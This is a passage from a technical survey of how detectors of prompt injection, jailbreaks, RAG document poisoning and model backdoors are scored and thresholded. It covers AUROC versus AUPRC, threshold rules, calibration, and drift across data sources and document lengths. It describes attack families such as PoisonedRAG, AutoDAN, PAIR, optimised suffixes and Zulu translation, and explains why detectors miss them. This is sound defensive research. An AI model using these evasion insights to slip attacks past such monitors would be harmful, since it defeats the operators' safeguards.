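That reversal is hard to reconcile with their other results. On the ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa did better at an FPR of 1%, catching 98.4% of injections against DistilBERT's 96.3%, and both caught more than 99% at an FPR of 5%. Because the TPR can't fall as the FPR rises, DeBERTa's average TPR up to an FPR of 10% would be at least (0.04 × 0.984 + 0.05 × 0.99)/0.10, or 0.889, even if it had caught nothing below 1%. With McClish's standardisation, the minimum would be 0.94. Shire and Kim don't state which clean prompts or which scaling they used for the partial areas, so the reversal remains unconfirmed.

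Their precision figures are consistent with the formula. Shire and Kim fixed each detector's threshold on the validation prompts and calculated what its precision would be as injections became rarer:

| Clean prompts : injections | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

Each column is calculated from one ratio, the TPR divided by the FPR, which is about 75 for DeBERTa and 39 for DistilBERT. In the last row, the odds that a DeBERTa flag is correct are therefore 75 to 999. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, is usually the main figure reported for such detectors, but it can hide this fall in precision because it also depends on the mix of injections and benign prompts. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.988 on test data in which 53% of the prompts were injections. With 99 benign prompts for each injection, it would be about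 0.60.

These calculations assume that clean prompts in use resemble those in the test. Shire and Kim also used public data sets to collect 872 harmless prompts that mention security, system prompts or instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of ordinary clean prompts. If all clean traffic resembled these 872 prompts, DeBERTa's precision at 99:1 would be about 3%. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms and warn against treating the rate as a forecast. However, a company that runs a security help desk may receive many similar prompts.

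None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. They then retrained DeBERTa with 419 additional harmless examples that contained security language. Its FPR on 600 similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the 872 public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. An evaluator could therefore find the retrained detector almost free of false alarms or badly overcautious, depending on which clean prompts they used.

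### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the TPR, at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, has several slightly different definitions. A common one sets the threshold at each poisoned document's score in turn and averages the resulting precisions. In the ten-document example from the start, these precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so the AUPRC is 0.854.

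If every clean document in that example appeared ten times, the precisions would be 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, and the AUPRC would fall to 0.60 while the AUROC stayed at 0.875. When a detector guesses at random, its flags are correct about as often as poisoned documents occur, so its AUPRC is roughly the prevalence, which falls from 0.40 to 0.06. An AUPRC of 0.60 could therefore be barely better than chance or very good, depending on the prevalence in the test set.

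The proportion of poisoned documents in the test set can change which detector has the higher AUPRC. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents, Y has an AUPRC of 0.89 and X has 0.85. With one poisoned document in a thousand, X has 0.035 and Y has 0.009. Y has the higher AUROC in both cases.

A steady AUPRC can be a sign that the share of poisoned passages in the test set never changed. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) propose a two-layer defence in *RAGuard*. The first layer trains the retriever to rank poisoned documents lower. The second regenerates the answer without each retrieved document in turn and removes the document whose absence changes the answer most, taking the model's uncertainty into account. In a supporting experiment, they trained a classifier to tell poisoned passages from the originals using only the text. On Natural Questions, its AUPRC stayed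 between 0.717 and 0.720 as the poisoning level rose from 5% to 30%.

If only the mix had changed, the classifier's AUPRC should have risen with the share of poisoned passages, but it seems unaffected by the amount of poisoning. The other results for the 5% level are a precision of 0.851, a recall of 0.228 and an accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) of 0.594, which together imply that about half of the test passages were poisoned. If 500 of 1,000 test passages are poisoned, the classifier catches 114 of them, and a precision of 0.851 implies 20 false alarms among the 500 clean passages. The other 480 clean passages are classified correctly, so 594 of the 1,000 decisions are correct, which matches the reported accuracy. If 50 of the 1,000 were poisoned, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 0.96.

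The same check shows that half the passages in each test set were poisoned, whatever the stated poisoning level. The percentages evidently describe the data from which the test sets' pairs of poisoned and clean passages were drawn. A classifier that guessed at random would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.50 in every row. The classifier's FPR works out at 4%, so its precision would be about 23%, rather than 85%, in a stream where 5% of passages were poisoned.

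Kumar and colleagues also trained two classifiers on eight measurements, such as how far the answer changes when a document is removed. They report an AUPRC of 0.377 for logistic regression, a simple linear model, and 0.732 for a neural classifier, which they describe as nearly double. The precision, recall and FPR of both classifiers imply that about 37.5% of the test documents were poisoned, so random guessing would have an AUPRC of about 0.375. By this measure, logistic regression did about as well as random guessing, and the neural classifier's score is nearly double what chance would give. Three of the measurements compare the answer with the known correct one, which an operator wouldn't have.

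### Does imbalance favour precision-recall?

The usual advice is to prefer precision-recall plots when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of an ROC plot can misjudge a classifier because they misinterpret specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. In the earlier calculation, for example, a detector with a specificity of 99% had a precision of only 8.7%.

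McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that AUPRC is the better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. They show that both areas can be written as averages over the same thresholds, one at the score of each poisoned document:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all documents flagged)

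The two measures differ because of the division in the second line. At a high threshold the detector flags few documents, so each false alarm lowers AUPRC more than it would at a low threshold. AUROC weights false alarms equally at every threshold.

In the original ten documents, a clean document ranks just above a poisoned one twice, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and again with 0.50 and 0.40. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.917. Swapping the upper pair raises the AUPRC from 0.854 to 0.917, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.888. McDermott and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, AUROC weights such mistakes equally while AUPRC gives more weight to those at high scores. AUPRC's emphasis on high scores makes sense when false alarms do more harm than misses. When misses do more harm, the evaluator should care more about poisoned documents with low scores,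 however rare they are.

Detectors A and B from the earlier comparison have equal AUROCs of 0.875, but A has an AUPRC of 0.893 and B has 0.804, because A puts three poisoned documents at the top of its ranking. That order suits an operator who can't tolerate false alarms, but not one who must catch every poisoned document.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's warning that readers can misjudge precision from ROC plots still holds despite this argument, but it is not a reason to choose a detector by its AUPRC on an arbitrary test mix. For a filter with a known limit on false alarms, the TPR at that limit is the more direct measure, and the formula then gives the precision for any prevalence the operator expects. Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR to precision and recall for a similar reason, because the prevalence is often unknown.

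Choosing a detector by AUPRC can also favour the part of the data where positives are more common. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Selecting random changes to the scores by AUPRC improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second, while selecting by AUROC improved both. Their tests on real data sets gave mixed results when the groups had similar prevalences. Prevalence could differ much more in a RAG database that combines open web pages with internal files, and a detector chosen by AUPRC might then become better at finding poisoned documents among the web pages and worse among the internal files.

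## Rules for choosing the threshold

The TPR at a 1% FPR describes what a detector can do if the operator finds the threshold that produces that FPR. Operators and researchers use several rules to find a threshold. They may keep the software's default of 0.5, or maximise a summary of the two error rates such as F1 or Youden's J. They may also minimise the expected cost of errors, or limit the share of clean documents that the detector flags. On the ten documents from the start, these rules give three different thresholds:

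| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Threshold if every clean document appeared ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 3/4 | 2/6 | 0.50 |
| Highest F1 | 0.40 | 1 | 2/6 | 0.90 |
| Highest Youden's J | 0.40 | 1 | 2/6 | 0.40 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm | 0.40 | 1 | 2/6 | 0.90 |
| Highest clean score | 0.80 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 0.80 |

The rules perform this differently only because the scores of poisoned and clean documents overlap. If every poisoned document scored well above every clean one, almost any rule would perform well.

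### The default of 0.5

Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1, and the software flags anything at or above 0.5 unless the operator changes the setting. This rule needs no data. If the number is a true probability, the rule also minimises the total number of errors, because the detector then flags the documents that are more likely poisoned than clean. The scores in the example are not true probabilities, and a threshold of 0.70 would catch the same three poisoned documents as 0.5 with one fewer false alarm.

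Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tested the default threshold of 0.5 on PromptGuard, Meta's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. They used about 24,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary chat, harmless requests from applications, and requests with injected instructions. At the default, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the injections and flagged 2.9% of the harmless prompts. Reducing the FPR to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which lowered the TPR to 12.8%. Meta had reported a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1% on its own data. No threshold would have brought PromptGuard near Meta's figures on these prompts, so the default was only part of the problem. These results apply to the version of PromptGuard available in January 2025.

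If a detector's scores were true probabilities for the traffic it handles, at least half of the documents flagged at the default threshold of 0.5 would be poisoned, however rare poisoning was. The rarity of attacks would then be no reason to reject the default, as Jacob and colleagues do because it treats misses and false alarms as equally important. But developers often train on balanced data. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts and 10,000 injections. For a detector calibrated to such a mixture, a score of 0.5 means a probability of only 0.1% in a stream where one document in a thousand is poisoned.

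### Maximum F1

In terms of counts, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged documents + poisoned documents).

The evaluator calculates F1 at every threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest value. This requires labelled poisoned and clean documents in the proportions the detector will encounter in use. In the example, the highest F1 is 8/10, at a threshold of 0.40. If every clean document appeared ten times, F1 at that threshold would fall to 8/28. The best threshold would then be 0.90, where F1 is 4/6 and the detector catches only half of the poisoned documents.

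The formula also determines how suspicious a document must be for flagging it to raise F1. If lowering the threshold flags an additional group of documents, of which a share q is poisoned, each one adds an average of 2q to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. F1 therefore rises if 2q is larger than the current F1. At the best threshold, the share of poisoned documents among those with exactly that score is half the highest F1, so maximizing F1 tolerates false alarms most when the detector is weak. A detector whose highest F1 is 0.80 should flag documents down to a 40% probability of being poisoned, while one that reaches only 0.10 should flag them down to 5%. A worthless detector gets its highest F1 by flagging everything.

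Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts. They chose each detector's threshold on validation data and kept it for three outside test sets, each half attacks and half harmless prompts. On all three, the detector with the highest macro-F1 did not have the highest TPR at a 1% FPR. On the broadest set, the language model DeBERTa had a negligibly higher macro-F1 (0.753) than another model, RoBERTa, combined with handwritten rules (0.750), but at a 1% FPR DeBERTa caught 34% of attacks and the combination caught 46%. On a set of attacks and harmless prompts with suspicious wording, a simple word-frequency model had the highest macro-F1, but at a 1% FPR it caught 23% of attacks and DeBERTa caught the most, 35%. This second result is less certain because DeBERTa's TPR varied a lot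 among the three versions they trained on different splits of the data.

### Youden's J

W. J. Youden proposed his index in 1950 as a summary of medical tests, although C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. It is

J = TPR − FPR,

the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. J is 0 for a detector that flags poisoned and clean documents equally often, and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, J is highest at a threshold of 0.40, where it is 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. The next best value is 0.583, at 0.70, where the detector misses one poisoned document but flags only one clean document instead of two.

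A threshold of 0.40 blocks a third of all clean documents. The threshold that maximizes J is the same at any prevalence, because J gives the TPR and the FPR equal weight. An evaluator can therefore find it on a test set with an unrealistic proportion of poisoned documents, which isn't possible with F1. But the rule gives a poor threshold when poisoning is rare. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, the detector would flag 333 clean documents for each poisoned one it caught.

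### Minimum expected cost

An operator who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can derive the threshold from that judgement. Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let p be the probability that a document with a given score is poisoned. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs r, and correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the document then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × r. Blocking is cheaper when 1 − p is less than p × r, which means

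p > 1/(1 + r).

This is called Elkan's threshold, after the computer scientist Charles Elkan. It is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad, about 0.01 if a miss is a hundred times as bad, and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad.

The same reasoning identifies a point on the ROC curve. Hand's formula for the loss, rewritten with r and with π again for the prevalence, gives an expected cost per document of

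π × r × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. It reduces the total cost as long as the rise in TPR, divided by the rise in FPR, is greater than

(1 − π) / (π × r).

The best operating point is where a line with this slope, moved down from the top left corner, first touches the curve. In the example π is 0.4, so the slope is 1.5 if the two errors are equally bad. The line touches the curve at three points, for the thresholds 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, because the detector makes two errors at each of them. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the slope drops to 0.5 and only 0.40 is best. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the slope rises to 4.5 and only 0.90 is best.

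These formulas also give the values of r implied by the other rules. Maximising J corresponds to a slope of 1, so r must equal (1 − π)/π. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, that means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Maximising F1 corresponds to r = 2/F1 − 1, which is 1.5 for a detector that reaches an F1 of 0.80 and 19 for one that reaches 0.10. The relative harm of a miss would then depend on the quality of the detector, which is the same fault that Hand found in AUROC.

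Finding the best point on the ROC curve requires labelled poisoned documents like those the detector will process. Elkan's threshold requires calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, about one in five documents with a score of 0.2 are poisoned. Applying a threshold of 0.25 directly to the example's raw scores would catch all four poisoned documents but flag three clean ones, for a total cost of 3. A threshold of 0.40 would reduce the total cost to 2.

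Operators can calibrate a detector by comparing its scores with the actual share of poisoned documents at each score and adjusting the scores to match. A common method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains why some of their detectors did badly at low FPRs, though they ran no calibration study. Poor calibration can't explain a low TPR at a 1% FPR, because that TPR depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling doesn't change. It could still explain why a threshold that gave a good macro-F1 on validation data gave a worse one on other data.

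### Correcting for a different prevalence

Probabilities calibrated on a balanced set are far too high for a stream in which poisoning is rare. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability that a document is poisoned divided by the probability that it is clean. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the product of the odds before seeing the score, π/(1 − π), and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among poisoned documents than among clean ones. If only the mixture changes, the likelihood ratio for each score stays the same. To go from an old prevalence π₀ to a new one π₁, the operator therefore calculates

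new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Suppose a detector calibrated on equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents gives a document a 0.95 probability of being poisoned, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan's threshold is then 1/21, or 0.048. The document's odds of being poisoned are 0.95/0.05 = 19 in the calibration set. In a stream with one poisoned document in a thousand, the odds fall to 19/999, a probability of 0.019. This is below the threshold, so the operator should keep the document. At a prevalence of 9%, the lowest that Kumar and Sahaym found among the documents retrieved for targeted questions, the probability would be 0.65 and the operator should block it.

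The operator can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, the odds from the original scores must exceed 999/20, or about 50, which corresponds to a score threshold of 0.980. The 50 is also the slope (1 − π)/(π × r), because with balanced calibration data the odds for a given score equal the likelihood ratio, which is the slope of the ROC curve at that score.

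The correction for prevalence fails if the documents themselves change. A new attack could make a score of 0.95 more or less common among poisoned documents, and the correction would not restore the calibration.

### A quantile of the clean scores

An operator can set a threshold that limits false alarms without any poisoned documents, because the FPR depends only on clean ones. The operator scores a calibration set of n clean documents and places the threshold at the k-th highest score. With 1,000 documents and a target FPR of 1%, for example, k would be 10. This helps because clean documents are plentiful, while operators rarely have examples of future attacks.

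The true FPR at this threshold is the share of all future clean documents that will score at or above it. It varies with the documents that happen to be in the calibration set, and we can calculate its distribution without knowing anything about the detector. Assume that the clean scores are independent draws from one distribution and that ties don't occur. For each calibration document, let u be the probability that a new clean document would score higher. The top 3% of clean documents have a u of at most 0.03, the top 50% have a u of at most 0.5, and so on, which means that u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The calibration set therefore gives n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true FPR is the k-th smallest of them. It is at most x exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most x, so

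P(FPR ≤ x) = sum over j from k to n of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × xʲ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

If the threshold is set at the k-th highest of n clean scores, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, whose mean is k/(n + 1). A threshold at the highest of the six clean scores in the example has an expected FPR of 1/7, but there is a 5% chance that the true FPR is above 39%. With 1,000 clean documents and k = 10, the expected FPR is 1.0%. The true FPR then has a 95% chance of lying between 0.48% and 1.70%, and a 46% chance of exceeding the intended limit of 1%.

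Neyman-Pearson classification, which maximises the TPR under a fixed limit on the FPR, can reduce this risk. The operator chooses k so that, under the Beta distribution, the FPR has only a small chance of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 clean documents, a threshold at the fifth highest score has a 2.9% chance of giving an FPR above 1%, and one at the sixth highest has a 6.6% chance. An operator who wants 95% confidence would choose the fifth and accept an average FPR of about 0.5%. With fewer than 299 clean documents, even the highest score can't give 95% confidence that the FPR is within 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 documents.

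Conformal methods use the same ranks but provide a weaker guarantee. They give each new document a p-value of (1 + m)/(n + 1), where m is the number of the n calibration documents that score at least as high. The operator flags documents with p-values at or below the chosen limit. The FPR then stays within the limit on average over calibration sets, which matches the Beta distribution's mean of k/(n + 1), but it can exceed the limit for the operator's own set. With six clean calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, so a conformal detector with a 5% limit would never flag anything.

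Neither guarantee concerns poisoned documents, so a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy both while catching almost none of them. The guarantees also depend on the calibration documents being independent, truly clean, and similar to future traffic. If the five highest-scoring of the 1,000 were undetected poisoned documents, the tenth highest score would be only the fifth highest among the clean ones. The FPR would then be about half what the operator intended, and the detector would miss more attacks.

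Ties can also make a target impossible to reach. Jacob and colleagues compared seven detectors and looked for a threshold that gave each an FPR of 0.05%. For three of them, including the smaller version of their own detector, they found no such threshold below 1.0 and recorded a TPR of 0%. This would happen if too many harmless prompts scored at or extremely close to the maximum.

### A threshold from one attack, used on another

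One can also set the threshold from poisoned documents alone, as *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does for a detector that compares search rankings. BiRD retrieves documents for the user's question, then uses each retrieved document as a query. Poisoned documents written for one question resemble each other, so the ranking for a poisoned document tends to agree with the ranking for the question. The score is the document's similarity to the question divided by one minus the correlation between the two rankings. This score can be far above 1, so a default threshold of 0.5 would make no sense.

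Gao and colleagues scored documents from the PoisonedRAG attack on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, and chose a threshold of 2.5 from the distribution of scores. They applied it unchanged to a prompt injection attack. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B and three retrievers, the attack succeeded on 27%, 22% and 25% of questions. All three rates were lower than under the competing defences. Gao and colleagues concluded that the threshold "generalizes well" to the new attack.

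Their comparison for this test leaves out the undefended system. In their main results for the same model and documents, the injection attack succeeded on 26% of questions with each retriever when there was no defence. BiRD therefore made almost no difference on average, and it ranked first because the other defences made the system more vulnerable. The same threshold worked well against PoisonedRAG itself, reducing the success rate from 85–88% to 17–27%.

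Poisoned scores alone also contain no information about false alarms. When there was no attack, the system answered about 80% of questions correctly without BiRD but only about 61% with it, probably because the filter removed useful clean documents. A calibration set of clean documents would have let Gao and colleagues estimate the false alarms at a threshold of 2.5 before they used it.

### Choosing the threshold on the evaluation set

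Choosing the threshold on the test documents makes a detector look better than it is. A worthless detector, which ranks documents at random, has a true J of 0 at every threshold. But if the evaluator chose the threshold with the highest J on the example's ten documents, that J would average 0.32 over the 210 possible orders of poisoned and clean documents. In 19 of those orders, or 9%, it would be at least 0.667, the value that the example detector achieved. The bias shrinks as the test set grows. With 400 poisoned and 600 clean documents, the average best J would be about 0.04.

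*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports scores of this kind. The attack it studies plants one document that looks harmless and another that contains the harmful instructions, and it works only if the retriever returns both. Thornton tested several detectors on 67,941 documents from a security question-and-answer forum and on 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The best detector measures the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive queries. Its F1 was 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the forum. The paper calls these figures "best F1 scores", and an online summary describes them as F1 "under optimistic thresholding". Neither text defines its phrase, but together they suggest that Thornton chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test documents.

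Thornton also checked for overfitting by splitting the data into training and testing halves. The gap between the halves was below 0.01 on Wikipedia and zero on the forum, so there is no sign that choosing the threshold inflated these scores much. But the check may not be very sensitive. Each attack scenario had one target query and five harmless ones. If the detector's scores came from so few queries, they could take only a few distinct values, and both halves could easily lead to the same threshold. The comparison between the two collections also used few poisoned documents, with nine attacks on each collection and two documents per attack.

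When the evaluator sets the threshold for a chosen FPR on the evaluation set, the reported FPR equals the target by construction, so it is not a measurement. Jacob and colleagues set every detector's threshold this way and acknowledge that they should have used their validation data. At their strictest target, an FPR of 0.05%, there could be at most 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 prompts had been harmless. In that case, by the Beta distribution, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.026% to 0.082%. This uncertainty is much too small to change their main finding, that their largest detector has a TPR of 94.8% at a 1% FPR, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier detector.

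Setting the thresholds on the validation data would have removed the bias, but that set was too small for their stricter targets. It had about 1,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmless, and even a threshold at the highest of 500 clean scores has an average FPR of 0.2%. Akinrele and Gowda had only 41 harmless prompts in each validation set, enough for an average FPR of 2.4% at best. They chose their macro-F1 thresholds on those sets but read the TPR at 1% FPR from the ROC curves of the test sets. An evaluator reporting results at an FPR of 0.1% therefore needs several thousand clean documents to set the threshold, and a separate set of similar size to measure the resulting FPR.

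## Whether a threshold holds on new documents

A threshold set at a quantile of clean scores keeps its intended FPR only if the calibration documents and the new documents come from the same source. Clean documents from another source may score higher or lower, which would change the share of them that the threshold flags.

Suppose a detector's scores for a company's clean and poisoned reports are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the clean reports and 91% of the poisoned ones. If the scores for clean and poisoned posts from a web forum follow the same distributions shifted up by one point, that threshold flags 26% of the clean posts. The AUROC is 0.983 for both collections, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

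### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect on detectors of jailbreaks, with harmless prompts in the role of clean documents. Four of their detectors read a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for the same 1,600 prompts.
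- GradSafe works with gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that training on a prompt would call for, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden layers.

A fifth detector, the baseline, measures the perplexity of short stretches of the prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreaks. Each family contains attacks made by one method, such as translating a harmful request into Zulu.

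They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to the intended 5%. They then used the same thresholds on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users:

| Detector | Lowest FPR among the four models | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
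| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 17.4% |

A calibration set of 200 prompts is small enough to explain some of the excess. By the Beta distribution from the previous section, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4% without any change of source, and the 500 test prompts add some error. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, if both sets came from one source, the measured FPR would exceed about 9% only 5% of the time. Sixteen of the twenty combinations of detector and model exceeded that level, and most still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the size of the calibration set can't account for the gap.

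They found similar results on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so unlabelled attacks among the harmless prompts probably don't explain the results. Moving thresholds between ToxicChat and WildChat produced less error than moving them from Dolly to either one.

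Part of the reason may be that the reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe included 300 from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts would then resemble the reference prompts and score low, which would make the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. But the perplexity baseline uses no reference prompts, and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%.

A change of source can also make a threshold too strict. HiddenDetect's FPR on Mistral fell to 2.6%, and the detector caught only 3.7% of the attacks, whereas it caught 9.4% when the threshold came from ToxicChat.

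Other detectors show the same drift. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a language model, by measuring how often the model accepts the next words that a second model proposes. The paper reports that acceptance is high on structured tasks, where few continuations are plausible, and lower and more variable when the model writes summaries. An ordinary summary therefore looks more suspicious than an ordinary answer to a maths problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe of model activations on every ordered pair of 20 domains, setting the threshold for a 5% FPR in the first domain and applying it in the second. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but the median FPR was 7%, and in the worst twentieth of the pairs it was at least 26%.

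### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. With false alarms under control, large differences between the attack families became visible. On Llama-2, where the FPR was 5.4%, the results included:

| Attack family | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (jailbreak templates evolved by a program) | 0.969 | 93.6% |
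| SAA (a template with an optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR (prompts refined by another language model) | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Zulu (requests translated into Zulu) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge (a collection of jailbreak prompts) | 0.895 | 54.8% |

MTK has a slightly higher AUROC on SAA prompts than on PAIR prompts, yet it caught 11% of the SAA prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts. On average, an SAA prompt scored higher than 94.2% of the harmless prompts, but a prompt had to score higher than about 95% of them to be flagged. The SAA scores were close together, so most were just below the threshold. The PAIR scores were more spread out, with many above the threshold and some low enough to bring the average down.

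Tehabsim and colleagues found that allowing the FPR to rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR on SAA from 11.4% to 100%. On 500 harmless prompts, that is an increase from 27 to 38 false alarms. With 1,000 calibration prompts, chance alone could put the true FPR anywhere between about 3.7% and 6.4%, so another calibration sample from ToxicChat might have given a very different TPR.

The published SAA prompts all make the same request, which might explain why their scores were so close together. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues attached the SAA templates and suffixes to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 93.5% once the suffixes were removed, so on that model the suffixes kept most of the requests below the threshold.

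They call a case like SAA on Llama-2 an operating-point failure, because the detector scores the attacks above most harmless prompts but not above the threshold. In a ranking failure, the detector does a poor job of scoring attacks above harmless prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC on SAA with Llama-3 was only 0.090. It caught none of the SAA prompts at a 5% false-alarm limit, and no reasonable increase in that limit would have helped. An operator facing an operating-point failure can consider accepting a few more false alarms, but a ranking failure requires a different signal or different training.

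Operating-point failures were common. For 11 of the 16 pairings of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at the 5% limit. Average AUROCs reached 0.962, but at a 1% limit no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

A detector can also fail at its operating point because its threshold is in the wrong place. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for a 1% FPR on harmless standalone prompts and then applied them to emails and tables, some of which contained an injected instruction. One detector was a general language model asked to judge whether a text contained an injection. Its FPR on the clean documents was only 0.1%. It missed 80.5% of the instructions designed to change the form of the target model's output, for example by translating it, although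 its AUROC on them was 0.909.

Biswas concludes that only the judge's threshold was wrong. Lowering it would use more of the 1% FPR allowance and could catch more attacks. But the judge's AUROC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee that it would catch many at a 1% FPR. SAA's AUROC on Llama-2 is higher, yet its TPR is low. Biswas's table of re-tuned thresholds covers only the three other detectors.

ProtectAI-v2, one of those three, ranked the same attacks against clean documents worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.424. Its FPR on the clean documents was 39.7%, and resetting the threshold for a 1% FPR on them raised its miss rate from 69.3% to 99.3%. The test texts were short, with a median length of 19 tokens (words or parts of words), so these rates may not carry over to full-length documents.

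### Why long documents raise more false alarms

Even if the source stays the same, a threshold can fail because the documents get longer. A short instruction hidden in a long text has little effect on an average over the whole text, so some detectors score overlapping windows of a few words each and flag the document if any window reaches the threshold. Let p be the chance that a clean window causes a false alarm. If the N windows of a clean document are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the document's FPR is

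1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01 and 402 windows, the FPR is 98%.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how this affects DeFuse, a detector of injected instructions that wait for a trigger. It scores windows of 15 words, starting a new one every five words, and takes the highest score. For each length, they cut 500 clean documents from a collection of emails and compared them with 500 that contained an injection. The threshold was 0.5 throughout. The last column of this table gives the FPR that the formula predicts for p = 0.02, a value chosen to fit their results:

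| Words | Windows in a clean document | AUROC | Measured FPR | FPR from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 1.0000 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 0.9997 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Neighbouring windows share ten words, so they aren't independent, but the formula still comes close to the measured rates. The AUROC hardly changes because, at each length, the window with the injection usually scores higher than any clean window. At 2,000 words, DeFuse flagged every clean document at a threshold of 0.5, but a higher threshold would have caught 96.8% of the injected documents without flagging any of the 500 clean ones.

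Szczepaniak and colleagues also set a threshold for a 5% FPR on Enron emails and used it on four other collections. When they cut all documents to 100 words, the FPR on the other collections was between 5.5% and 8.5%. When they used full-length documents and a new threshold set on Enron emails, the FPR rose to 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on US government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words.

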